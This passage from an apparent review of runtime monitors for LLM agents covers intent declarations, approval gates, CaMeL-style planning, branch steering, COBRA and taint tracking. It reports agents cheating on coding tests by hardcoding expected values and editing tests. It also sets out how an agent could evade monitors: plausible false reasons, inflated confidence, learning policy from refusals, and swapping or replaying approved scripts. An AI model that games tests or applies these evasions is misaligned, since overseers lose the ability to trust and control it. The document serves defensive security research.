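| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Cheating runs | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Declared type contradicted by the check | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheating disclosed in the agent's own reasons | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Bobadilla and colleagues call a cheating run exposed if the check contradicts it, the agent discloses it, or both. Let *C* be the set of contradicted runs, *D* the set of disclosed runs and *N* the number of cheating runs. The exposure rate is

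|*C* ∪ *D*| / *N* = 44/49 ≈ 90%

The agents had also disclosed the cheating in all three contradicted runs, so *C* lies inside *D*. If Bobadilla and colleagues had left out the file comparison, the rate would still have been 90%. The comparison alone exposed 3 of 49 runs, or about 6%.

The 90% figure therefore mostly measures candour. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values" so that the tests would pass. The agents had no reason to hide what they were doing, because the software recorded its findings without acting on them and nothing in the set-up rewarded an agent for going unnoticed. An agent that wanted to avoid detection could give a plausible reason and a truthful type, and the mechanical check would find no contradiction. Three of the five silent runs already looked like this, although the agents may not have meant to conceal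 anything. In each, the agent changed a test and gave as its reason only a description of the problem, for example that the test's expected value was wrong.

The mechanical check did so poorly partly because it covered only shell commands. The agents mostly edited code with separate file tools, which they used 1,989 times. By comparison, they declared 98 shell commands as lasting changes. The software itself assigned the type of each file-tool action, so the agent made no declaration to check against what it did. All 33 runs that fitted code to the faulty tests changed the code with these file tools.

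Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a declared type for file edits too. This could catch an agent that describes an edit to a test as a brief experiment, but it would probably not help with the 33 runs. An agent that writes a dishonest solution and declares a lasting change has described the edit correctly. The cheating is in what the new code does, which none of the seven types covers.

Altered tests are easier to deal with because EPISTEME can also flag any change to files on a protected list, whatever the agent declares. With the test files on that list, it should have flagged all 16 runs that altered them. A protected list is a limit on targets, which manifests already contain. The exposure rate does not count these flags.

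Disclosures would also be harder to find in practice than in the experiment, where two people looked for them only in calls that the researchers had already identified as cheating. A reviewer without that help would have had to search almost 7,000 calls. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96%, and in four of the cheating runs the test file was broken, so the agent may have been repairing it. The declarations are still useful for reviewing a cooperative agent's work, since a plain admission is much quicker to understand than a list of changed files.

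### Approving exactly what runs

EPISTEME can prove a declaration false only after the command has run, which is too late to stop a payment. If a monitor approves actions in advance, the agent may be able to change the action between approval and execution. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) studies this problem using a design in which a planner drafts an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The adversary is either the agent or someone who controls it through injected instructions. This adversary can write any command but cannot modify the gate, the rules or the log.

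The first version of the gate checked a fingerprint of the action's description. An agent could obtain approval for a harmless script, replace the script's contents and have the executor run the new contents under the old approval. In tests that really executed the scripts, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied the approval to the exact bytes of the script. Let *b* be the bytes that the gate approved, *b*′ the bytes about to run, and *H* a function that computes a fingerprint. The executor now runs the script only if

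*H*(*b*′) = *H*(*b*) and nobody has used the approval before

After this change, none of the seven substitutions ran. The benchmark includes 31 cases of tampering with approved actions or their approvals. Having the executor check the bytes itself raised the share of these cases blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, so three still got through.

The condition about earlier use guards against replay, in which an agent runs an approved action again. A replayed script has the same bytes as the approved one, so the fingerprint cannot detect the replay. An earlier version of the design let approvals be reused and blocked 77.8% of replays. Limiting each approval to a single use raised the figure to 100%. The flaw had been easy to overlook because each replay appeared in the log as an ordinary approved action, and Jing found it only by replaying a used approval. For the accounts agent, a replay could mean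 paying a €320 invoice twice, with each payment below the €500 limit.

A byte-for-byte match guarantees only that the script that runs is the one that was approved. If a script pays every invoice in a folder, an attacker who can add an invoice can change what the script does without changing its bytes. To prevent this, the approval would also have to cover the data the script reads, for example through a fixed copy of the folder.

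Most of the benchmark's attacks involve no change after approval. They express a forbidden operation in a form that the gate's rules do not recognize, which is another kind of semantic gap, between the text of a command and its effect. Jing measured how many of 117 such attacks each version of the design let through:

| Version | Attacks let through |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% |
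| Full gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% |
| The same, with the executor's check of the bytes | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox as well | 7.7% |

Checking the bytes makes no difference here, because the harmful content was already there when the gate approved it. The sandbox helps a lot because it acts on the file that a command reaches, however the command refers to it. These figures count every request for human approval as granted, which is a pessimistic but reasonable assumption for an agent working alone.

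The 7.7% came from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox in a copy of the system. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is a coincidence, since the simulation had predicted that five other attacks would succeed. One of the five that took effect exposed a real flaw in the sandbox, which blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the disk volume that held the workspace. In a separate comparison of 88 commands with and without the sandbox, it stopped 45 that would otherwise have run, so it does seem to help, even though the simulation misjudged individual cases.

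The added security also led the full system to refuse 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). In most of these cases, the gate had approved the action, but the sandbox permitted a narrower set of folders. All the tests ran on one Windows computer with a benchmark that Jing wrote, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The finding about approvals should carry over better, because any system that approves one thing and runs another has the same weakness.

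### A proposed standard for declaring each step

If every supplier uses its own form of declaration, auditors will find it hard to compare agents. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a draft with no official standing, and such drafts are valid for at most six months. An access token already records what an agent may do. Sato wants the agent to add, before each action, what it is trying to do and why:

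1. The agent submits the action it wants together with a declaration. This gives the name of the action, the goal, the basis for the decision, the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether a human should decide.
2. The enforcement software checks that the declaration is complete, belongs to the current session and has not been used before.
3. The software signs the declaration and stores it in a log that the agent cannot edit.
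4. Only then does the software apply its policy and allow or refuse the action.
5. After an allowed action, the software compares the name of the action in the declaration with the name in the record of what it executed.

The log gives investigators a statement that the agent cannot rewrite after something goes wrong. The comparison in the last step is much weaker, because Sato defines a match as two identical strings of text. A declared payment matches an executed payment whoever receives the money. A declared "look up supplier" matches an executed "look up supplier" even if the dishonest lookup tool changes the ledger. This comparison involves only labels, whereas EPISTEME at least compares a declaration with changes to files. The draft acknowledges that the declaration "records the agent's declared intent; it does not verify it".

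Organizations can also write policies that depend on the declared confidence, which gives a dishonest agent a reason to exaggerate. The draft's main safeguard is a warning when an agent often declares high confidence in requests that are then refused or sent to a human. By default, the threshold is 40% of the high-confidence declarations in a window of at least ten, although the draft's formal wording inverts the ratio and would flag almost any confident agent. Even with the wording corrected, the warning would miss an agent whose inflated confidence gets its actions approved, because only requests that are refused or sent to a human count toward the threshold.

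The rules on refusals could help a mimic more directly. When the software refuses an action, it must tell the agent which parts of the declaration, if changed, would have led to approval. Sato includes this so that honest agents don't waste effort on retries that would fail, but it also gives an adversary a partial description of the permitted set P. The draft elsewhere forbids guidance that reveals the policy's thresholds, but its own example of helpful guidance names a required confidence of 0.75. A limit on repeated refusals, after which a human has to decide, restricts how much an agent can learn this way, but it may not help if one refusal reveals enough.

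Sato defines three levels of protection for the enforcement software. At the lowest level, it can be a library inside the agent's own process, which has the weakness Pirch and colleagues found in existing agents. At the middle level, it runs as a separate process with a signing key the agent cannot reach. At the highest level, it runs in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. The higher levels make a declaration harder to forge or suppress, but all three compare the same two names.

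## Harm through branches the plan already allows

A monitor that compares only the names of declared and executed steps still lets the agent choose the steps. A stricter design fixes the whole program before the agent reads any outside content, then runs only that program. This prevents someone who controls an invoice or a webpage from adding a step. But most useful programs contain branches, and the agent's choice of branch often depends on what it reads during the run.

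### A planner that never reads the content

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and uses two language models. The planner reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails, invoices and webpages, but it has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

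1. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The planner never reads the answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

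The accounts agent's program might have four steps: read an invoice, have the quarantined model extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account in the ledger, and pay. Hidden text in the invoice can make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, but it cannot add a fifth step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts control-flow integrity to agents. An agent has this property if its execution stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A single CaMeL agent has it, so the permitted set P contains only the paths through one program. These are usually far fewer sequences than a list of allowed actions would permit.

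The guarantee can fail when CaMeL agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to summarize job applications and send the summary to a coworker. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent as part of its request, so that agent's planner trusted it and planned an extra email to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0% with a version that passes instructions and data through separate channels.

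Even a single agent that follows its plan can act on bad values. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attack on data needs no hidden instruction, because the agent can carry out the intended steps and still transfer money to an account the attacker chose. CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule for payments:

send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)

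A value is tainted if it derives from untrusted data. If the ledger counts as trusted, the accounts agent's payee passes, but the amount always comes from an invoice, so the rule would block every payment. The owner could accept tainted amounts of up to €500, but then the fraudulent €480 invoice would pass too.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to establish what the separation and the tags achieve against leaks. The standard of comparison is a reference agent that runs the same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted content. An agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker could not also learn from the reference agent. Dongol considers three agents that read a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, then reply:

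- The first has no tags. The quarantined model can copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends.
- The second has tags, and its monitor refuses to send anything computed from the notes. Nothing leaks, but the agent cannot send an honest reply either.
- The third has the same tags and a branch. It sends the number 1 or the number 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check. If the model answers 1 exactly when the notes contain a certain value, the attacker learns this from the number that arrives.

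The third agent never sends a private value, but its choice of branch reveals the information. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values according to the branches they depend on. This mode is designed to close the channel, but Dongol did not model it.

### Plans for agents that operate a screen

CaMeL works best with tools whose names and arguments have clear meanings. Some agents instead take screenshots and click on coordinates, and the same click might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. The planner also has to write its program without knowing whether the browser is open, whether a notice covers the page, or where a button is.

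In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) presented CaMeL-NOVA, which adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner still writes the whole program in advance, but it includes branches for the states it expects. A vision model describes the screen, a separate call compares this description with a predicted condition, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the interpreter takes the matching branch. Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where the tools are clearly defined:

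| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on screen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the nodes in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run, but the monitor would permit them all. A program without loops that has 40 yes-or-no branches has 41 paths if each branch lies inside the one before it. If the branches come one after another, it has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Real plans fall between these extremes.

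Designers can't simply remove the branches. On 60 tasks, an earlier version with an average of 11.3 branches per plan completed 11 within three attempts, compared with 35 for CaMeL-NOVA.

### Branch steering and data-flow integrity

Foerster and colleagues introduced the term "branch steering" for attacks that exploit the branches already in a plan. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, because many websites show them. The agent was therefore following its plan when it clicked the advertisement, which took it to a site that the attacker controlled.

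They tried to catch such attacks by checking the vision model's answers against a second source. A check that used the page's underlying structure flagged 6 of 10 runs of this attack, and a check that added a second model's reading of the screen flagged 5 of 10 runs of a more advanced version. The first check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3. These samples are small, but a check that misses around half of the attacks would not stop a persistent adversary for long.

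How much damage branch steering can do depends on what the plan contains. Foerster and colleagues go through the possible goals:

| Attacker's goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A search for one predictable item, such as a cookie notice |
| Make the task fail | One misdirected search that leads to a dead end |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A submission step in the plan and at least two false readings that fit together |
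| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later step that sends something, both misdirected |
| Carry out an action absent from the plan | Impossible under control-flow integrity |

Serious harm is therefore hard to cause in most tasks, but the accounts agent's job is to make payments. Suppose the owner asks it to pay an invoice if the supplier's website shows the work as finished, and otherwise to email the supplier. Both branches are reasonable, but the supplier controls the website and can trigger the payment by posting a false status. One false reading is enough, because the ledger provides the right account and the amount is €480.

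*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) treats such cases as failures of data-flow integrity, which requires outcomes to stay within what the user authorized, even when execution depends on untrusted data. This property covers both the branch the agent takes and the arguments of each action. The owner authorized payment only for finished work, so the €480 payment violates data-flow integrity even though the agent followed its plan.

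The name comes from software security, where data-only attacks leave control-flow integrity intact, as *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) proposed a defense. The compiler lists the instructions that could legitimately have written each value the program reads, and the program stops if any other instruction wrote the value last. If an intruder overwrites a stored login result, for example, the check fails because the instruction that wrote the new value is not on that variable's list. The lists include every legitimate writer, so the check raises no false alarms.

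This test would not help the accounts agent. The quarantined model is supposed to record whether the work is finished, so a check on who wrote the value would pass even though the value is wrong. Data-flow integrity for agents therefore has to refer to the user's authorization, which no compiler can work out from the plan.

### Limits on each branch

COBRA, the defense that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted:

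1. The planner writes a program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, the planner asks the user.
2. Ordinary code finds the branches in the program. The planning model then specifies which destinations, operations and argument values each branch allows.
3. During the run, a vision model reports what is on the screen in a fixed format, such as a number for a price. The interpreter uses these reports to choose among the branches.
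4. COBRA combines the limits of the current branch with those of any branches around it, and drops a branch's limits when the agent leaves it.
5. Two proxies, programs through which the agent's traffic has to pass, check each web request and each Model Context Protocol call against the limits in force.

The proxies check requests because a click alone does not show what it will do. For instance, if a branch allows a purchase at $40, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in the price field.

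Let *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ be the limits of the branches that the agent is currently inside, from the outermost to the innermost. A request *r* passes only if it satisfies all of them:

*L*₁(*r*) ∧ *L*₂(*r*) ∧ … ∧ *L*ₖ(*r*)

A single set of limits for the whole task would have to allow everything any branch needs. COBRA would stop the accounts agent from making a payment while it was on the branch for emailing the supplier.

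An agent can take the wrong branch and still stay within its limits. For example, the payment for unfinished work satisfies every limit on the payment branch. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot establish that a branch's condition is true, and do not count how often an agent repeats a permitted operation. COBRA's protection against the payment comes before the task starts, when the planner should detect that only an untrusted website can confirm the work and ask the owner about it. This protection depends on a language model recognizing the problem.

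### Testing the protections one at a time

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure both the threat and the defense. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and adjustments to patients' medication. They ran some tasks under several attacks, for a total of 199 attack cases, and included 138 harmless cases. Each of the nine suites targets one of COBRA's protections. They ran every attack against the complete system and again with the targeted protection switched off.

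| Property that the suite tests | Attack cases | Success with that protection off | Success against CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in a web request stay within limits | 26 | 100% | 96% |
| Requests go only to authorized sites and operations | 24 | 100% | 88% |
| Tool calls stay within limits | 15 | 67% | Not applicable |
| Limits still hold when an action moves between web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% | 89% |
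| Critical values come from a trusted source | 33 | 55% | 100% |
| Approved descriptions have not changed | 5 | 80% | Not applicable |
| Actions outside the plan cannot run | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Permissions end when the agent leaves a branch | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| Limits hold through four nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| All suites | 199 | 87.4% | 87.8% |

The last column covers only the 74 attack configurations that other agents could also run. Of these attacks, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent, which looks at the screen before choosing each action, and 65 (87.8%) succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. Fixing the plan in advance therefore made almost no difference on this benchmark.

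This comparison disadvantages CaMeL-NOVA, which runs without CaMeL's data policies because they are hard to apply to clicks. Most of the suites also test whether an attack can succeed within the plan, where CaMeL-NOVA offers no protection. On OS-Harm, an existing benchmark for computer-use agents, CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA both stopped all 51 prompt-injection attacks. CaMeL-NOVA's frequent failures in the suite on actions outside the plan are strange, since control-flow integrity should rule these actions out. Perhaps its plans already contained another route to the same harm.

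None of the 199 attacks succeeded against the complete version of COBRA, while 174 succeeded with the targeted protection off. COBRA also blocked legitimate actions in 4 of the 138 harmless cases (2.9%), three in the suite on leaving a branch and one in the suite on nested branches. These results are strong evidence that COBRA's components work as designed. They are weaker evidence about attacks that none of the components addresses, because the same researchers wrote the benchmark and the defense, and the suites follow those components.

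Some attacks failed because COBRA stopped to ask the user a question. In the suite on trusted values, it asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked necessary information, and each of those runs ended there. In a follow-up on 11 tasks, a simulated user answered, and no attack succeeded. COBRA completed 10 of the 11 harmless tasks when the user supplied the missing value, but none when the user told it to use the value on file. An owner used to saying "send it to the usual address" would probably find that limitation frustrating.

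These follow-up runs tested missing values. Zingrillo and colleagues say the runs do not show that COBRA can reliably verify factual conditions, so it is unclear how often the planner would notice the problem with the supplier's website.

The limits also have to be right. For 30 cases, the researchers wrote down the correct limits by hand before running COBRA, then tested whether the generated limits allowed authorized operations and blocked unauthorized ones. The generated limits passed every test in 28 cases, blocked an authorized operation in one, and allowed an unauthorized operation in another. If one in 30 of the accounts agent's plans also allowed too much, an owner who requested a new plan every week would get one or two over-declared plans a year, though 30 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

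### Rules for sites and rules for operations

COBRA's precision depends on the information it has about a website. By default, it only restricts which sites the agent may contact. For finer limits, it needs a sitemap that lists the site's operations, the address for each one and the fields in a request. The user has to approve the sitemap, and COBRA stores a fingerprint of it, so any change requires new approval.

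Zingrillo and colleagues measured the difference on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on websites. Nineteen of its 21 attacks try to make an unauthorized request:

| Attacks | Number | Success with site-level rules | Success with operation-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a different site | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other operations on the same site | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 14 (73.7%) | 0 |

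In one case, the user wanted to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for storing and developing software. The injected instruction told the agent to add an access key to a software project. Both operations use the same site, so the site-level rule allowed both. With the sitemap, COBRA allowed the comment and refused the key. All the harmless tasks still worked.

The accounts agent would have the same problem at its bank. A rule that lets it contact only the bank's server would also let it raise a transfer limit or add a new payee, if that server handles those requests.

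Few websites publish such sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a program that explores a site and drafts one for people to review. In 25 browser tasks that involved a website, the drafts included every necessary operation for 18 and left out something the agent needed for the other seven. Of the 18, COBRA completed 11 with site-level rules and 10 of those 11 with the drafted sitemaps, so the finer rules reduced completions only slightly where a good sitemap existed.

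### Requests that look the same

The other two attacks on WASP used requests that the user had authorized. The harm was in the meaning of the text, and COBRA has no fixed rule for meaning. A polite comment and an offensive one can go to the same address in the same field.

A similar problem appeared on MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,223 attacks that work through misleading tool descriptions. In 1,210 cases, the attack changed which tool the agent called or what arguments it supplied, and COBRA blocked them all. In the other 13, the harmful call was identical to a legitimate one, and the harm came from what the tool's server did after receiving it. Limits on calls can't separate the two, just as they couldn't expose the lookup tool that changes the bank details it looks up. These cases make up about 1% of the benchmark, but that share reflects which attacks its designers chose to include, and a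 supplier who wanted to cheat would have good reason to choose this kind.

Some decisions depend on information that never appears in a request. An online shop's checkout request may list the items but not the total price, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen. An advertisement or a customer review on the screen could show a false price. The proxies also miss actions that use other channels, such as a desktop program that writes directly to a file.

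A fallback branch can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose the accounts agent pays a supplier €320 through a tool and the payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. If the plan's fallback is to pay through the bank's website, the agent will pay the supplier twice. Each request satisfies the limits, and COBRA does not count payments. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback can repeat an operation, but they did not test this. The planner could have the agent check the payment's status before using the fallback and stop if the status is still unknown.

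### The cost in completed tasks

A planner that cannot see the screen will sometimes fail to prepare for what appears on it. To measure how much this reduces task completion, Zingrillo and colleagues ran agents on 361 ordinary computer tasks and counted a task as completed if any of up to five attempts succeeded.

| Models | Tasks completed without COBRA | Tasks completed with COBRA |
|---|---|---|
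| Sonnet-5 in both roles | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |
| Kimi-k2.5 in both roles | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |
| UI-TARS alone; with COBRA, GPT-5 as planner | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |

The first two rows are the fair comparisons because the model stays the same within each. Sonnet-5 lost about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and Kimi-k2.5 lost about two fifths. In the third row, the agent also gained a much stronger planning model, so the apparent improvement can't be attributed to COBRA alone.

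The loss varies a lot between applications. With Sonnet-5, the number of completed spreadsheet tasks fell from 35 to 14 out of 47, possibly because the right steps often depend on what is in the cells. In the code editor VS Code, the number rose from 14 to 18 out of 23. These runs used only site-level rules, so nearly all of the loss probably comes from planning in advance rather than from blocked requests. On MCPTox, the agent completed 79% of its tasks under attack with COBRA and 100% without enforcement, a drop that Zingrillo and colleagues also attribute mainly to poor plans.

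Five attempts are also too many for tasks with lasting effects, such as payments. To improve the first attempt, the researchers had GPT-5 write five plans for each task and merge them into one program with more alternatives and fallbacks. With UI-TARS, the merged programs raised first-attempt completions from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks. Merging also adds branches, and the planner has to set the right limits for each.

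## Harm built from steps that are each permitted

COBRA checks every request against the limits of the agent's current branch, but a run can stay within all of those limits and still do harm through the combination of its steps. Suppose the accounts agent may export supplier records to a file, because the company's accountant needs them every month, and may send email, because suppliers ask when they will be paid. If it exports the records and emails the file to a stranger, it has used only these two permissions. *AgentGuardian* gives almost the same example, in which an agent saves sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file.

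Let *A* be the set of actions that a monitor approves when it judges each action separately. Its permitted set is then

P = *A*\*

where the star means any number of actions from *A*, in any order. If every step of a harmful sequence belongs to *A*, the sequence belongs to P. A monitor of this kind can exclude the sequence only by forbidding one of its steps altogether, and then either the accountant or the suppliers go without. Tighter limits on arguments reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the agent may email only addresses in the ledger, a stranger gets nothing, but a listed supplier could still receive its competitors' prices.

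The monitor therefore has to keep some record of earlier steps. AgentGuardian learns from harmless runs which tool may directly follow which, so it would block an email straight after an export if those runs never contained that sequence. If the check relies on these pairs alone, it has the same weakness as Tan and Maxion's window of two, and adding a familiar lookup between the export and the email could be enough to get past it.

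### Reviewing the plan as a whole

Another option is to judge the complete plan before any of it runs. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, an AAAI symposium paper, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated company systems in which one language model splits a request into three subtasks for other agents. The adversary is an employee with ordinary access who only submits one polite request. A manifest derived from that request helps little, because the request itself asks for something the company forbids.

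In one scenario, an employee asks for a live feed of customer account data so that board members can view it on their own devices. Extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them with an external refresh are each routine subtasks, but together they put customers' personal data in an outside workspace without the agreement that company policy requires.

Ahad and colleagues tried 14 scenarios from finance, security and human resources. They report that in 10 of them (71%), the plan broke company policy even though every subtask passed six families of safety classifier. They then tested two defenses that consider the whole plan. The Compositional Intent Verifier is a language model that has to name the policy clause a plan breaks. Four taint rules check for data leaving the company, retrieval of more data than the task needs, unapproved deployments, and combinations of fields that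 could identify a person. Together the defenses flagged all 10 plans and none of eight harmless ones.

The perfect detection rate is partly circular. A plan counted as a successful attack only if the verifier labeled it unsafe, so the verifier could not miss any of the 10. In the other four scenarios, a separate model also gave the plan a high score for policy violation, but the verifier's verdict was uncertain. If those four plans were harmful too, the verifier caught 10 of 14. The taint rules are a fairer test because they were not used to define a successful attack, and they flagged nine of the 10 plans. Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically only when the verifier's confidence exceeds 0.85. Four of the 10 plans met that threshold, so a person would have had to review the other six.

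The claim about six families of classifier is also too strong. Only two decided whether a subtask passed, and two more raised no flags. A fifth flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks in the attack plans and 7 of the 24 in the harmless plans, so it did little to distinguish them. The sixth examined whole plans and flagged 11 of the 14 attacks, but also all eight harmless plans. Most of these classifiers look for toxic text, dangerous requests or prompt injection, so it is not surprising that they missed breaches of a company's data policy.

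Ahad and colleagues argue that no better classifier of single subtasks could close the gap. They define a fragmentation score

*F* = 1 − max *f*(*T*ᵢ)

where *f*(*T*ᵢ) is a classifier's score for subtask *T*ᵢ and the maximum covers all subtasks and all deciding classifiers. A plan passes every classifier with threshold τ exactly when *F* > 1 − τ. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that a better classifier would also give the subtasks low scores. Their own evidence points the other way. When they asked a language model to look for a violation within a single step, it found one in all 14 plans. They also concede that the harm in one of the 10 successful attacks was visible in a single subtask.

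With only 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 71% runs from about 42% to 92%, and the scenarios were not a random sample of company requests, which adds further uncertainty. Eight harmless plans are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A verifier that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of approving all eight. The study is good evidence that such plans can occur and that reviewing the whole plan can expose them, but it doesn't show how often either happens in a real company.

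### Following data with labels

A plan review comes too early to catch an agent that changes course during the run. Taint tracking gives the monitor a memory for this purpose. Each piece of data carries a label, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. The tracking has three parts:

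1. Before the run, someone labels the sources, for example by marking the supplier ledger as sensitive.
2. When an action copies or combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. The symbol for this operation is ⊔, called a join.
3. Before an action affects the outside world, the monitor checks whether the destination may receive data with that label.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with Tether, their monitor for agents that run shell commands. An agent has a sensitive file listing a company's inventory and a public status report, and it may upload only public files:

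| Action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor without memory would have to treat them the same way. If the agent moves the inventory through several temporary files, the label moves with each copy, so one rule covers chains of any length.

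Tether distinguishes copying a file from reading it. A copy passes the label from one file to the other and leaves the agent unaffected. Reading puts the data into the agent's working context, which has its own label *C*. If σ(*f*) is the label of file *f*, then reading *f* and later writing to file *g* have these effects:

*C* ← *C* ⊔ σ(*f*)

σ(*g*) ← σ(*g*) ⊔ *C*

Everything an agent writes after reading a sensitive file is sensitive too. An agent that moves the file without reading it can do other work without restrictions.

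Labels can also be more detailed than "public" and "secret". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft in which a label can be the set of people who may read a document. Only people in both sets may read a text that combines two documents. If the owner, the clerk and the accountant may read the ledger, but only the owner and the accountant may read the payroll, the monitor would let the agent email a summary of both to the owner and the accountant but not to the clerk.

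Integrity labels work in the same way against injected instructions. Once an agent has read an email from a stranger, its context is untrusted, and FIDES can block it from sending mail to outside addresses. These restrictions would soon leave an agent that reads anything from outside unable to do much, so FIDES, like CaMeL, can store such content in variables that the planner doesn't read. With its policies in force, FIDES stopped all prompt injections on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement. With the policy checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

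### What happens to labels inside a language model

Tracing which parts of a language model's output come from which parts of its input is much harder than recording which file a program copied, which an operating system can do. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for information to get through without an obvious trace. The model can paraphrase a document so thoroughly that none of its phrases remain. A document can influence which tool the agent calls without contributing any words to the call. The agent can also store information in long-term memory and use it days later, in a session whose monitor has no record of where it came from.

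NeuroTaint examines the log after a run has finished. It compares texts by meaning as well as wording, and it keeps the labels of anything the agent puts into memory. It tests whether suspect content influenced a decision by removing or replacing that content and checking whether the agent would still have made the same call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of these, information from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200. The baseline, FIDES, missed 92 and wrongly flagged 106. FIDES treated any path from a source to a sensitive tool as a flow, so it also flagged agents that read a webpage and then wrote an unrelated report.

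This comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that the set-up did not suit those frameworks. It is also designed to prevent harm while an agent runs, so it makes sense for it to treat a possible flow as a real one. NeuroTaint can wait until the run is over, but that is too late to stop the accounts agent from sending the email.

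### Argus: rights from the request, holds in the kernel

Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (November 2026), combines taint tracking with permissions that it derives from the user's request. It works as follows:

1. Argus accepts a request only from channels that the user controls, such as the command line. Text that the agent retrieves later cannot add to the request.
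2. A language model that receives only the request lists the files and internet addresses it names and what the agent may do with each. Ordinary code discards any target that the request does not mention, and any right to modify or delete that the model cannot support with the user's own words.
3. The kernel lets most local actions proceed, such as reading files or writing in the project folder. It holds actions with outward effects: sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere, or deleting files that existed before the session.
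4. A held action goes ahead if the request or the administrator's list of trusted resources covers it. Otherwise, another language model judges whether the task needs the action, and it must be at least 70% confident to approve it.
5. If nothing approves the action, Argus ends only the process that attempted it, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

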